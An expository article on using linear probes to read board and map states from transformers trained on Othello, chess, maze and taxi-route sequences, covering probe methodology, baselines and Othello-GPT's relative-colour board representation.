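# Reading board and map positions from game-trained transformers with linear probes, and the objection from superposition

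## Models that see only moves

Linear probing is a way to find out what information a neural network holds. Researchers record the network's internal numbers on many inputs and fit a simple classifier, a weighted sum plus a constant, to predict a property of the input from them. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models, and since 2022 researchers have probed ones trained only on sequences of moves in Othello and chess games, mazes, and taxi routes through Manhattan. The training data contained no pictures of boards or maps, yet probes can recover the current position from the networks' internal numbers. An objection to taking these readings at face value comes from superposition, in which a network stores more properties than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A reading meant for one property then picks up traces of others.

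### Inside the network

A transformer's input is a sequence of tokens, and in most of these models one token is one move. After each token the network puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as a forecast of the next one. Training compares the forecast with the token that did come next and adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable. For a game with moves $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the quantity that training drives down is

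$$-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log p(y_{t+1} \mid y_1, \dots, y_t).$$

The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Each attention head computes a set of weights over the tokens so far and adds up transformed versions of their vectors in those proportions. Only attention lets one token's vector affect another's, and a mask keeps later tokens from affecting earlier ones. The MLP block works on one token's vector at a time. It contains a nonlinear step, so it can compute things that a weighted sum cannot, such as whether two conditions both hold.

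Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, and researchers call this running vector the residual stream. In a slightly shortened version of the notation that Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) use in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, the stream at token $t$ goes from layer $l$ to the next as

$$x_t^{l+1} = x_t^{l} + a_t^{l} + m_t^{l},$$

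where $a_t^l$ is the sum of the attention heads' outputs and $m_t^l$ is the output of the MLP block, which takes $x_t^l + a_t^l$ as its input. An activation is the value of this vector at a given layer and token. After $L$ layers,

$$x_t^{L} = x_t^{0} + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(a_t^{l} + m_t^{l}\right).$$

A final matrix turns the last activation into one score per token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, the last activation is the embedding plus 72 additions. Nanda and colleagues point out that any weighted sum of the stream's entries therefore splits into one part for each of these terms. If a weighted sum tracks the colour of a square, a researcher can work out how much each head and block contributed to it.

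A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "square D5 holds a black disc". Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that next-token training produces features because distinctions that improve prediction lower the training loss. Two Othello games whose boards differ only in the colour of D5 may allow different next moves, so a network that distinguishes them can predict those moves better.

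According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Nanda and colleagues trace to work by Mikolov and others in 2013, a network stores features as directions. When a feature is present, the activation shifts along a particular vector, called the feature direction. To read the feature, one projects the activation onto that vector, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the products. The hypothesis was controversial when Nanda and colleagues wrote, as they acknowledged. In a separate write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda argues for it partly on the grounds that directions are convenient for the network to use. A transformer consists largely of matrix multiplications, and one matrix can pick out any combination of directions in a single step. Nanda adds that projection isolates a feature cleanly if the directions are at right angles,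 and that superposition makes this messier.

### Othello in three moves

Othello uses an 8×8 board and discs that are black on one side and white on the other. The notation for the Othello models gives a square's row first, A to H from the top, and then its column, 1 to 8 from the left, whereas ordinary Othello notation uses letters for the columns. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, the four centre squares. Black moves first and the players alternate.

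A player places a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. All enclosed discs flip to the player's colour, and a placement that flips nothing is illegal. A player with no legal move passes. The game ends when neither side can move, and the player with more discs wins.

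| Move | Disc that flips | Black then holds | White then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | D4, E5 | D5, E4 |
| Black C5 | D5, in the column between C5 and E5 | C5, D4, D5, E5 | E4 |
| White C6 | D5, on the diagonal between C6 and E4 | C5, D4, E5 | C6, D5, E4 |
| Black D6 | D5, in the row between D4 and D6 | C5, D4, D5, D6, E5 | C6, E4 |

The transcript of this game is C5 C6 D6. Square D5 has changed colour three times, but it isn't in the transcript and never could be, because nobody can play on a centre square and the vocabulary has no token for it. The tokens also don't include the colour of the disc played. If nobody has passed, whether the move's number is odd or even shows who played it.

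Some facts about the board are easy to get from the transcript. A square outside the centre is occupied if its token has occurred, and Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent World Representations* that this is a linear function of the input. Colour is harder to work out because it depends on the whole history of flips, and a single move can flip discs at the far end of a line. A programmer would keep a board in memory and update it after each move, but a transformer cannot loop in this way. It processes all the tokens in parallel, and at each one it has to compute the current board within a fixed number of layers. Nanda considers this much harder than it looks at first, and harder than the same task in chess, where pieces at least keep their colour.

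### The models and their training data

Most of this research examines Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained. It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each playable square. It was trained on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. For a 60-move game, the network takes the first 59 moves as input and predicts moves 2 to 60. Its embeddings start from random values, so the token for C4 initially contains no information that C4 is below B4. The network never receives a board, the rules, a list of legal moves or the result of a game.

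Random play suits the purpose better than good play would. Random moves can't be predicted exactly, so the best forecast spreads its probability over the legal moves and gives almost none to illegal ones. The trained network comes close to this. In the games Nanda looked at, legal moves all had a log probability of around −2 (about 14% each), and illegal moves had one of around −11 (roughly 1 in 60,000). Legality depends on the board, so tracking the board helps the network lower its training loss.

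Memorizing games cannot explain the performance. On games outside its training set, the network's top choice is illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues then trained another copy on 20 million games, after removing every game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That training set could not have included the example above, yet the error rate on ordinary games was only 0.02%. Some boards in the test games could have come up in training through a different order of moves, but the network trains on move sequences, and those were new. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 140,000 games from human championships, with a fifth held back for validation. Its error rate was higher, at 5.17%, which could be due to the small number of games as well as their strategic character.

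Chess offers a way to tell these apart. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess. One has the same shape as Othello-GPT, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both read the game in the usual notation (1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 and so on), one character at a time from a vocabulary of 32, so each move takes more than one token. This text gives slightly more information than an Othello transcript, because "Nf3" specifies the piece, a knight, and the square where it lands, though not the square it came from. Again, the models are not given the rules or the board. The smaller model's moves are legal 99.6% of the time, and the larger model's 99.8%. Since people of varying strength played these games, the next character depends on more than the position,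 and representing other things besides the board, such as how good the players are, can help the network predict it.

The maze models are an odd case because their input contains the map, written as a list of connections between cells. In *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023), Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues trained small transformers to solve mazes, and *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) extended this work. Both use maze-dataset, which *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) describes as a library that generates mazes and converts them into tokens. Cells appear as coordinates and open passages as pairs, for example `(4,4) <--> (4,5)`. The network gets a list of such passages, a start and a target, and has to continue with the path. Each step of the path names its cell, so testing whether an activation reveals the current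 cell is of little interest. The network has to work out the layout of the whole maze from the separate connections.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built taxi routes from real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan and a graph of the island with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. (Some real crossings count as several intersections, where a turn is legal only from one side.) Each training sequence consists of an origin token, a destination token, the turns as compass directions such as N or SW, and an end token. They trained models on shortest paths, on shortest paths through a version of the graph with altered street lengths, and on random walks. The random-walk data contained 91 million sequences and 4.7 billion tokens. The model trained on it is far larger than the game models, with 48 layers, 1,600 dimensions and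 1.5 billion parameters. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, named these networks TaxiGPT and did most of their analysis on the random-walk model.

After the first two tokens, a taxi sequence names no intersections. At most one street leaves an intersection in any given direction, so someone with the street graph could work out the taxi's location from the origin and the turns. The network isn't given the graph or any coordinates, distances or street names, so it has to infer from the sequences which turns are possible at each intersection and where they lead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the same task with a narrower network (48 layers, 384 dimensions and 88 million parameters) and reports that extra depth helped a great deal and extra width hardly at all.

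### Why look inside

All of these worlds have a finite number of positions and a fixed rule that gives the next position for each position and legal move. Vafa and colleagues treat them as deterministic finite automata, the standard formal name for such systems. If $q_t$ is the position after $t$ moves and $\delta$ is the rule, then $q_{t+1} = \delta(q_t, y_{t+1})$. Unlike with ordinary text, a short program can replay any sequence and label every activation with the true position, without errors and for as many games as researchers want. The same program can list the legal moves for a position that never occurred in the game, so researchers can alter an activation and check whether the network's moves change as they should.

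A model can predict legal moves well without any information about the board, so checking its moves is no substitute for examining the network. Vafa and colleagues show this with a made-up game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A column remains a legal choice until it is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of one in seven carries no information about the grid, but with columns 1,000 discs high, it would predict a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

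A model's behaviour can also make its internal map look worse than it is. Vafa and colleagues tried to reconstruct a street map from TaxiGPT's routes, got streets with impossible orientations, and concluded that the underlying map was incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues examined the same network's activations and concluded that the map is faithful, and that the errors arise when overlapping intersection features interfere and the network loses track of where the taxi is.

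Can the current position be read from the activations of a network trained only on sequences of moves? And if a reading along a single direction gives "D5 is black" or "the taxi is at this intersection", does it mean what it seems to mean? The two best-studied cases differ greatly in how much room they have for separate directions. Nanda estimates that two directions for each Othello square would take up 128 of the model's 512 dimensions, which is a large share but fits. TaxiGPT has to distinguish 4,580 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, so their directions cannot all be orthogonal.

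## How a linear probe reads a position

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to study what a network's intermediate layers do. They found that a linear rule could separate the classes better at deeper layers.

### Fitting the probe

Let $h$ stand for the activation $x_t^l$ at one layer and one token, which in Othello-GPT is a vector of 512 numbers. For each square $s$, the probe has a matrix $W_s$ with three rows of 512 weights, one row per class, and a vector $b_s$ of three constants. The classes are black, white and empty, or else mine, yours and empty from the point of view of the player about to move. The probe's forecast for the square is

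$$p_s = \mathrm{softmax}(W_s h + b_s), \qquad p_{s,c} = \frac{\exp(w_{s,c}\cdot h + b_{s,c})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(w_{s,c'}\cdot h + b_{s,c'})},$$

and its answer is the class with the highest probability. Adding the same vector to all three rows leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between rows matter. To compare "mine" with "yours", for instance, the probe computes

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{mine}}}{p_{\text{yours}}} = (w_{\text{mine}} - w_{\text{yours}})\cdot h + (b_{\text{mine}} - b_{\text{yours}}),$$

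which is a reading along a single direction plus a constant. Three classes give two independent directions per square, and this agrees with Nanda's count of 128 for the whole board.

To train the probe, researchers run the network on a set of games and store each activation with the true board. They then adjust the weights and constants to minimise the cross-entropy over the $N$ stored activations,

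$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{64N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{s=1}^{64} \log p_{s,\,c_s^{(n)}}\!\left(h^{(n)}\right),$$

where $c_s^{(n)}$ is the true class of square $s$. The network itself stays frozen throughout. If its weights could change too, training might push the board into activations that did not contain it before.

Nanda and colleagues left out the constants, so each of their probes has 512 × 64 × 3 = 98,304 weights. They fitted a separate probe for each layer because the activation changes between layers, and the scores then indicate where in the network the board becomes readable. They had 3.5 million training games, but the fit settled after about 100,000 samples. They stopped training when the loss on 512 validation games no longer improved, and measured accuracy on another 1,000 held-out games. Only the held-out accuracy counts, because a probe with almost 100,000 weights can fit accidents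 of its training data.

### Reading coordinates

A taxi's position is also a point on a map, and to predict coordinates researchers replace the classifier with a regression. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, did this for the latitude and longitude of named places in Llama-2, a family of language models. They put the activations in the rows of a matrix $A$ and the true coordinates in the rows of $Y$, and fitted a ridge regression:

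$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y.$$

The penalty $\lambda$ keeps the weights small. Gurnee and Tegmark chose its value by leave-one-out cross-validation within the training set, predicting each example from a probe fitted to the rest. Subtracting the averages from $A$ and $Y$ beforehand has the same effect as fitting a constant. The usual score is $R^2$, one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. A perfect prediction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. On held-out places, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes of the largest Llama-2 model scored 0.911 for the world and 0.359 for New York City.

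A probe trained on coordinates can produce a map that the network doesn't contain, as Gurnee and Tegmark point out. Suppose a network has one direction for each country but no information about where the countries are. A regression can give each country's direction a weight equal to that country's latitude, and the probe will then place every city near the middle of its country using locations that came only from the labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving whole countries out of the probe's training data. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put that place itself, which would be 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when countries were left out. The probes put unseen countries in roughly the right relative position but not in the right absolute one, and Gurnee and Tegmark call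 this weak evidence that the network represents space. The same doubt applies to a taxi model with one direction per intersection, since a regression could supply the street plan.

### Averages instead of fitted weights

A simpler method fits nothing. Researchers average the activations in which a property holds, average those in which it doesn't, and subtract:

$$d = \mu_{\text{on}} - \mu_{\text{off}}.$$

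With many classes, such as the intersections of Manhattan, they can subtract the average over all activations instead. To decode a new activation, one can pick the class whose mean is nearest. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\|h-\mu_c\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - 2\,\mu_c\cdot h + \|\mu_c\|^2,$$

and the first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean is the one with the largest value of $\mu_c\cdot h - \tfrac12\|\mu_c\|^2$. This is again a weighted sum plus a constant. Nearest-mean decoding is therefore a linear probe too, with class averages in place of fitted weights.

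The two methods generally give different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a 2026 paper that uses both, explains that the difference of means depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression (the two-class version of the probe above) uses all the activations to separate the classes as well as possible. For example, suppose a feature adds (2, 0) to the activation when it is present, and background variation unrelated to the feature adds either (−3, −3) or (3, 3) with equal probability.

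| Feature | Background | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | (−3, −3) | (−3, −3) | −3 | 0 |
| Off | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |
| On | (−3, −3) | (−1, −3) | −1 | 2 |
| On | (3, 3) | (5, 3) | 5 | 2 |

The class means are (0, 0) and (2, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly how the feature moves the activation. It is useless as a classifier here because nearest-mean decoding sets the threshold at 1 on the first coordinate and gets two of the four cases wrong. A fitted probe uses the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the background and gets all four right. Its second weight is as large in magnitude as its first, although the feature never changes the second coordinate. Someone who read the probe's weights as the feature's effect would wrongly conclude that the feature lowers that coordinate.

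*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves that if two sets of weights give the same average output for every example, logistic regression favours the one whose output varies less. Here the readings along both directions average 0 with the feature off and 2 with it on, but the background gives the first reading a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 0.

More generally, if $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations within each class, a least-squares fit points along

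$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{on}} - \mu_{\text{off}}).$$

Adding independent noise of variance $v$ to each coordinate changes the fitted direction to $(9+v,\,-9)$. With $v = 1$ it is (10, −9), which is 42° away from the difference of means. With $v = 81$ it is (90, −9), and the angle is only about 6°, because a noisy second coordinate does little to cancel the background. A ridge penalty $\lambda$ has the same effect as noise of variance $\lambda/n$ for $n$ examples. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) shows that as the penalty grows, the ridge direction approaches the covariance between activation and target, which for a feature that is either on or off is the direction of the difference of means.

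A weakness of averaging is that the difference of means can include background that tends to accompany the feature. If the background is (3, 3) in two thirds of the cases with the feature on, and in one third of those with it off, the difference of means becomes (4, 2), although the feature still adds only (2, 0). The fitted probe still reads along (1, −1), which cancels the background, and it makes no errors. When several features overlap, a fitted probe can cancel the others in the same way.

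The angle between the two directions varies in practice. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), the average cosine between them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.99 and 0.98 for compassion in two language models. For honesty it was 0.94 in one model and 0.80 in the other, where the two classes overlapped more. Differences of means also tend to be more reproducible than probe weights. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) compares directions computed from separate halves of the same data. For one model on English text, the two differences of means had a cosine of 0.858 and the two sets of probe weights had a cosine of 0.516. On Yoruba text, the same model gave 0.105 and −0.016, so neither method found a stable direction.

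Beckmann and colleagues tried both methods on TaxiGPT, and the difference-of-means directions decoded intersections more accurately. This may be because there are so many classes. Fitting 1,600 weights for each of the 4,516 intersections in their analysis means estimating over seven million numbers, and a fitted boundary needs far more examples than an average to estimate reliably.

### What counts as a good score

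Calling every square on an Othello board empty is right about 46% of the time over a full game, because the 60 playable squares fill up one at a time. This beats random guessing among the three classes, which is right one time in three. Nanda and colleagues use a stronger baseline. For each square at each move number, they choose the colour that was most common in 60,000 training games, which is right 61.8% of the time without using the moves of the game being tested.

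Another standard comparison is to fit the same probe to a network with random weights. Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% for this, depending on the layer. This is oddly low, since guessing "empty" everywhere would score higher, so beating it proves little. In other settings an untrained network is much harder to beat. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, fitted linear probes to ELMo, a language model, to predict which of 45 types, such as noun or verb, each word belonged to. The probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but they also scored 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word embeddings. A network with random weights still preserves information about which word came in, and the word alone is usually enough to predict its type.

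Hewitt and Liang's main proposal is a control task, which tests how much the probe can learn by itself. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network learned nothing about these labels in training, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

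| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe raises its accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 20 points on the meaningless one, so the slightly higher score on the real task is poor evidence of anything extra in the network. But the linear probe also memorises a lot, scoring 71.2% on the meaningless task. Ranking layers by selectivity can reverse their ranking by accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's second layer are less accurate than those on its first, but their selectivity is higher (31.4 against 26.0).

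The argument for keeping probes weak is especially strong for games. The moves determine the board, so any activation that preserves the list of moves contains the board in principle. As Hewitt and Liang point out, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from an encoding that loses nothing. On Othello, it could learn the rules for flipping discs and replay the game itself, and its score would then measure the probe's abilities rather than the network's. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activation's values. The network might store something in a form that no weighted sum can read, so researchers often fit a nonlinear probe as well. Gurnee and Tegmark gave theirs 256 hidden neurons, and $R^2$ for world locations in the largest model rose only from 0.911 to 0.926.

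Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need baselines but object that control tasks give a word the same label everywhere. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task allows it only one label, which makes the task unlike language and rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially when the probes were applied to a random network instead of a trained one. If the control task measured the probe alone, changing the network should not have affected accuracy.

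For models that track a changing state, other ways of scrambling the labels make more sense. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used small networks that track parity, nested brackets or the rearrangement of three items. Its control assigns the whole sequence of correct states from one input to another input. Probes trained on these swapped labels were only as accurate as predictions based on position in the sequence alone, about 50%, 24% and 18% on the three tasks. With the true labels, probes scored essentially 100% on the first two tasks and at least 94% on the third. An Othello control built this way would keep the fact that boards fill up over time but break the link between a particular game and its board.

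Even a probe that passes these tests may be reading something shallow. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to compare each score with a floor, which is what simple facts about the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input permits. The probe then earns credit for the share of the gap that it closes:

$$U = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

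Garg applied this to Gurnee and Tegmark's results. Counting short strings of letters in a place's name predicts its world coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.61. The probe on the largest model reaches 0.911, which closes 77% of the gap between 0.61 and a perfect score. For New York City, the letter counts alone reach 0.33, so the probe's 0.359 could come from little more than borough names and street numbers. In Othello, the ceiling is 100%, and the floor, based on who placed each disc, is well above 61.8%.

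### Squares and whole boards

Board probes usually report the share of squares they classify correctly, which sounds better than the share of boards. Suppose a probe is right on 99.2% of squares. If its errors were independent, it would get a whole board right with probability

$$0.992^{64} \approx 0.60,$$

so four boards in ten would contain at least one mistake. At 99.6%, the best layer average that Nanda and colleagues report, the same calculation gives 77%.

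Errors are unlikely to be independent, because missing one line of flips makes several squares wrong at once. Without assuming independence, the same per-square accuracy is consistent with a wide range of whole-board accuracies. A probe with 99.2% per-square accuracy makes 0.512 errors per board on average. If no board has more than one error, 51.2% of boards have an error and 48.8% are fully correct. If the errors are concentrated in as few boards as possible, 99.2% are fully correct. Researchers therefore have to count the fully correct boards directly. Whole-board accuracy matters in Othello because one wrong disc can make a legal move look illegal.

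Nanda and colleagues did apply the stricter standard when they looked for the earliest layer at which the probes had all 64 squares right. Late in the game, a growing share of positions had no layer that met this standard. They also tried two easier standards, which required the probes to be right on 90% of the squares or only on those squares that suffice to make each legal move playable.

This problem doesn't arise for a taxi, which is at one intersection at a time, but averages can mislead there too. Beckmann and colleagues report that at layer 18, 99.6% of intersections could be decoded with at least 90% accuracy on held-out data. An intersection that meets this threshold could still be misread up to one time in ten.

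### Present and used

A high score on held-out games, well above the floor, shows that the activations contain information about the board in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Later layers of the network also begin with weighted sums, so they could extract it too, but the score doesn't show whether they do. The probe's weights are not part of the network, and a network can carry information that has no effect on its output. Nanda and colleagues call this an inherent issue with probing, which is "correlational, not causal". In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) rank claims about a feature, from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of what the network computes, and place a successful probe near the bottom. Claims near the top require researchers to change the feature inside the network and measure what happens to the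 output.

Emneby and colleagues found that a probe can read a network's activations accurately and still be almost useless for changing its predictions. They studied a four-layer transformer trained on symbols from a process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction of the next symbol depends on the probability of each hidden state, which can be calculated exactly. A regression without any penalty read these probabilities from the activations with a mean squared error of 0.000095, but shifting the activations along the probe's directions barely changed the network's predictions. With a small ridge penalty, the reading error was 42 times larger, yet the same kind of shift changed the predictions mostly as it should.

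Their explanation follows from the formula for a regression weight. Along each principal direction of the activations (a set of perpendicular axes on which the coordinates are uncorrelated), the weight is

$$w = \frac{\text{covariance with the target}}{\text{variance along the direction} + \lambda/n}.$$

Without a penalty on large weights, a probe can give a very large weight to a direction in which the activations hardly vary, because of a tiny covariance with the target. In the toy transformer, one direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ accounted for 91.5% of the squared weights, and changing the activation along it had almost no effect on the output. The problem did not show up on held-out sequences, where the unpenalised probe still had less than a tenth of the penalised probe's error.

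The result covers regressions on continuous targets, so it applies more directly to map coordinates than to the three-way classifiers used for Othello squares. Emneby and colleagues leave the theory for classifiers to future work. They don't claim that a penalty guarantees the probe will find a direction the network uses. They chose the value of their penalty by testing which one made the shifts work best.

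## Othello: the board is linear when colours are relative

The first probes fitted to Othello-GPT suggested that a weighted sum could not read the board. Li and colleagues labelled every square black, white or empty and fitted two kinds of probe at each layer. One was a linear probe without constants. The other, which they call a two-layer probe, has a hidden layer of its own:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 h)\big),$$

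where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. That step allows the probe to combine conditions in ways that a weighted sum can't. Li and colleagues report error rates, which the table converts to the percentage of squares classified correctly.

| Probe and network | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained | 78.1 | 79.5 | 79.6 | 79.4 | 78.9 | 78.4 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
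| Linear, random weights | 73.3 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 72.0 | 71.7 | 71.5 | 71.3 | 71.1 |
| Two-layer, trained | 88.7 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 97.6 | 98.2 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Two-layer, random weights | 74.5 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 74.0 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.6 |

The trained network beats the random one by only 5 to 7 points with a linear probe, but by up to 24.5 points with a two-layer probe. The extra layer hardly helps on the random network. Li and colleagues repeated the fits with 100 random seeds, and the standard deviations never exceeded 0.1 points, so chance in the fitting doesn't explain the difference. The model trained on championship games scored lower but showed the same pattern, reaching at most 76.4% with linear probes and 90.6% with two-layer probes.

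Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". When they used the two-layer probe to edit activations, the network's moves changed to fit the edited board, so it was hard to argue that the probe was just computing the board itself.

This looked like a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda saw two possible explanations. The network might store the board in a form that no weighted sum can read and use it in that form, or it might store simpler features linearly, from which the two-layer probe computed black and white. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted the second explanation before the answer was known, while Li's co-author Martin Wattenberg thought the representation was really non-linear.

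### The neuron that alternated

Nanda found the answer through a single neuron (a unit inside an MLP block). He took the first 30 moves of a game and made a second version that differed only in the last move, G1 instead of H1. (The post counts columns from zero, so its square names are converted here.) The change made C1 illegal. He then ran the network on the second version, copying in the values of individual neurons from the first to see which restored the high score for C1. Neuron 1393 in the sixth layer alone restored about 75% of it.

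To see what this neuron responds to, Nanda ran the network on 50 games and looked at the 1% of positions that activated it most. In some of them D2 was black and E3 was white, and in others the reverse was true. Within a game the neuron was active on alternate moves, which were odd in some games and even in others. Once he inverted the colours on every second move, the pattern was consistent. The neuron was active when the opponent had a disc on D2 and the player about to move had one on E3. He later found that it also responds to C1 being empty. Together these conditions make C1 a legal move, because a disc there would enclose D2 along the diagonal.

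Several other neurons made sense only with the inverted colours. Nanda guessed that the linear probes had failed because the players take turns. To test this, he kept the black/white/empty labels and trained one probe on odd moves and another on even moves. Both were close to perfect, and the direction from white to black in one was nearly the negative of that in the other. A probe trained on one player's turns also worked fairly well on the other's if he swapped its black and white answers, although it was less accurate in the corners.

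The project took about 20 hours, and Nanda acknowledges its shortcuts in the post. Nanda scored the probes on 100 games and left out the first and last five moves of each, partly because the activation vector on the first move is about 20 times as long as on any other. Leaving out these moves made the task somewhat easier than the one Li and colleagues had set. Nanda and colleagues later trained probes directly to classify squares as mine, yours or empty.

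### Why black and white defeat a weighted sum

Suppose the network stores two features linearly. Let $M$ be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $T$ be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A linear probe for black can then compute $aM + bT + c$ and classify the disc as black when the result is positive.

| To move | Disc is | $M$ | $T$ | Weighted sum | True colour |
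|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | mine | +1 | +1 | $a+b+c$ | black |
| Black | yours | −1 | +1 | $-a+b+c$ | white |
| White | mine | +1 | −1 | $a-b+c$ | white |
| White | yours | −1 | −1 | $-a-b+c$ | black |

To get all four cases right, the sum must be positive in both black rows and negative in both white rows. But the two black rows add up to $2c$, and so do the two white rows. So $2c$ would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible for any choice of $a$, $b$ and $c$. This relation is an exclusive-or, because the disc is white when either it is "yours" or white is about to move, but not both.

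A linear probe could still succeed if the network had also computed and stored the product $MT$, which is the absolute colour. The poor scores indicate that the network hasn't, at least not in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

If the four cases are equally common, the cross-entropy is lowest when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, and the probe then gives each colour a probability of one half. This goes a long way towards explaining the scores. About 46% of squares are empty over a full game, so a probe that recognised every empty square and tossed a coin for the colour of every disc would be right on

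$$0.46 + \tfrac12 \times 0.54 = 0.73$$

of squares. Nanda and colleagues report about 75% for linear black/white/empty probes at every layer after the first block. The 79.6% in Li and colleagues is higher. They split individual positions at random between training and validation, so positions from one game could end up on both sides, whereas Nanda and colleagues tested on separate games, but it isn't clear whether this accounts for the difference.

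The exclusive-or disappears when $T$ is constant. On black's turns the absolute colour is simply $M$, and on white's turns it is $-M$, which is why Nanda's two probes pointed in nearly opposite directions. A probe with a hidden layer can handle both turns at once. For example,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(M+T-1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-M-T-1)$$

is 1 in both black rows and 0 in both white rows, so two hidden units per square are enough. Nanda suspects that the two-layer probe had learned something like this, though he offers it as speculation.

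In the game C5 C6 D6, the disc on D5 changes colour with every move, but it always counts as "yours" relative to the player about to move. The disc on D4 stays black throughout, yet its relative label goes from "mine" to "yours", back to "mine" and to "yours" again. A disc therefore keeps its relative label when it flips and changes it when it does not. Relative labels may seem odd to a person watching the board, but they are convenient for predicting legal moves because the same rule applies to both players. With absolute colours, the network would need one version of the rule for black and another for white.

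Which moves are legal also depends on whose turn it is, and counting moves isn't always enough to determine that, because the transcript doesn't mark passes. Garg found that the network's top choice was legal in 99.94% of all positions and 98.67% of those after a pass, so it must usually detect from the moves that a player has passed.

### Accuracy with relative labels

The new labels raise the linear probe's accuracy above 99%. The table gives results from Nanda and colleagues for the state of each square and for whether the latest move flipped it.

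| Linear probe | Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine/yours/empty, accuracy (%) | 90.9 | 94.8 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Newly flipped, F1 score (%) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

The scores in the top row must belong to the activations after each layer, although the original numbers the columns from 0 to 7, with 0 standing for the activation before the first layer. That activation contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence. In a separate check, Nanda and colleagues found that their probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 76.8% of the time at that stage, so it can't have classified 90.9% of squares correctly there. The flip scores presumably also belong to the activations after each layer.

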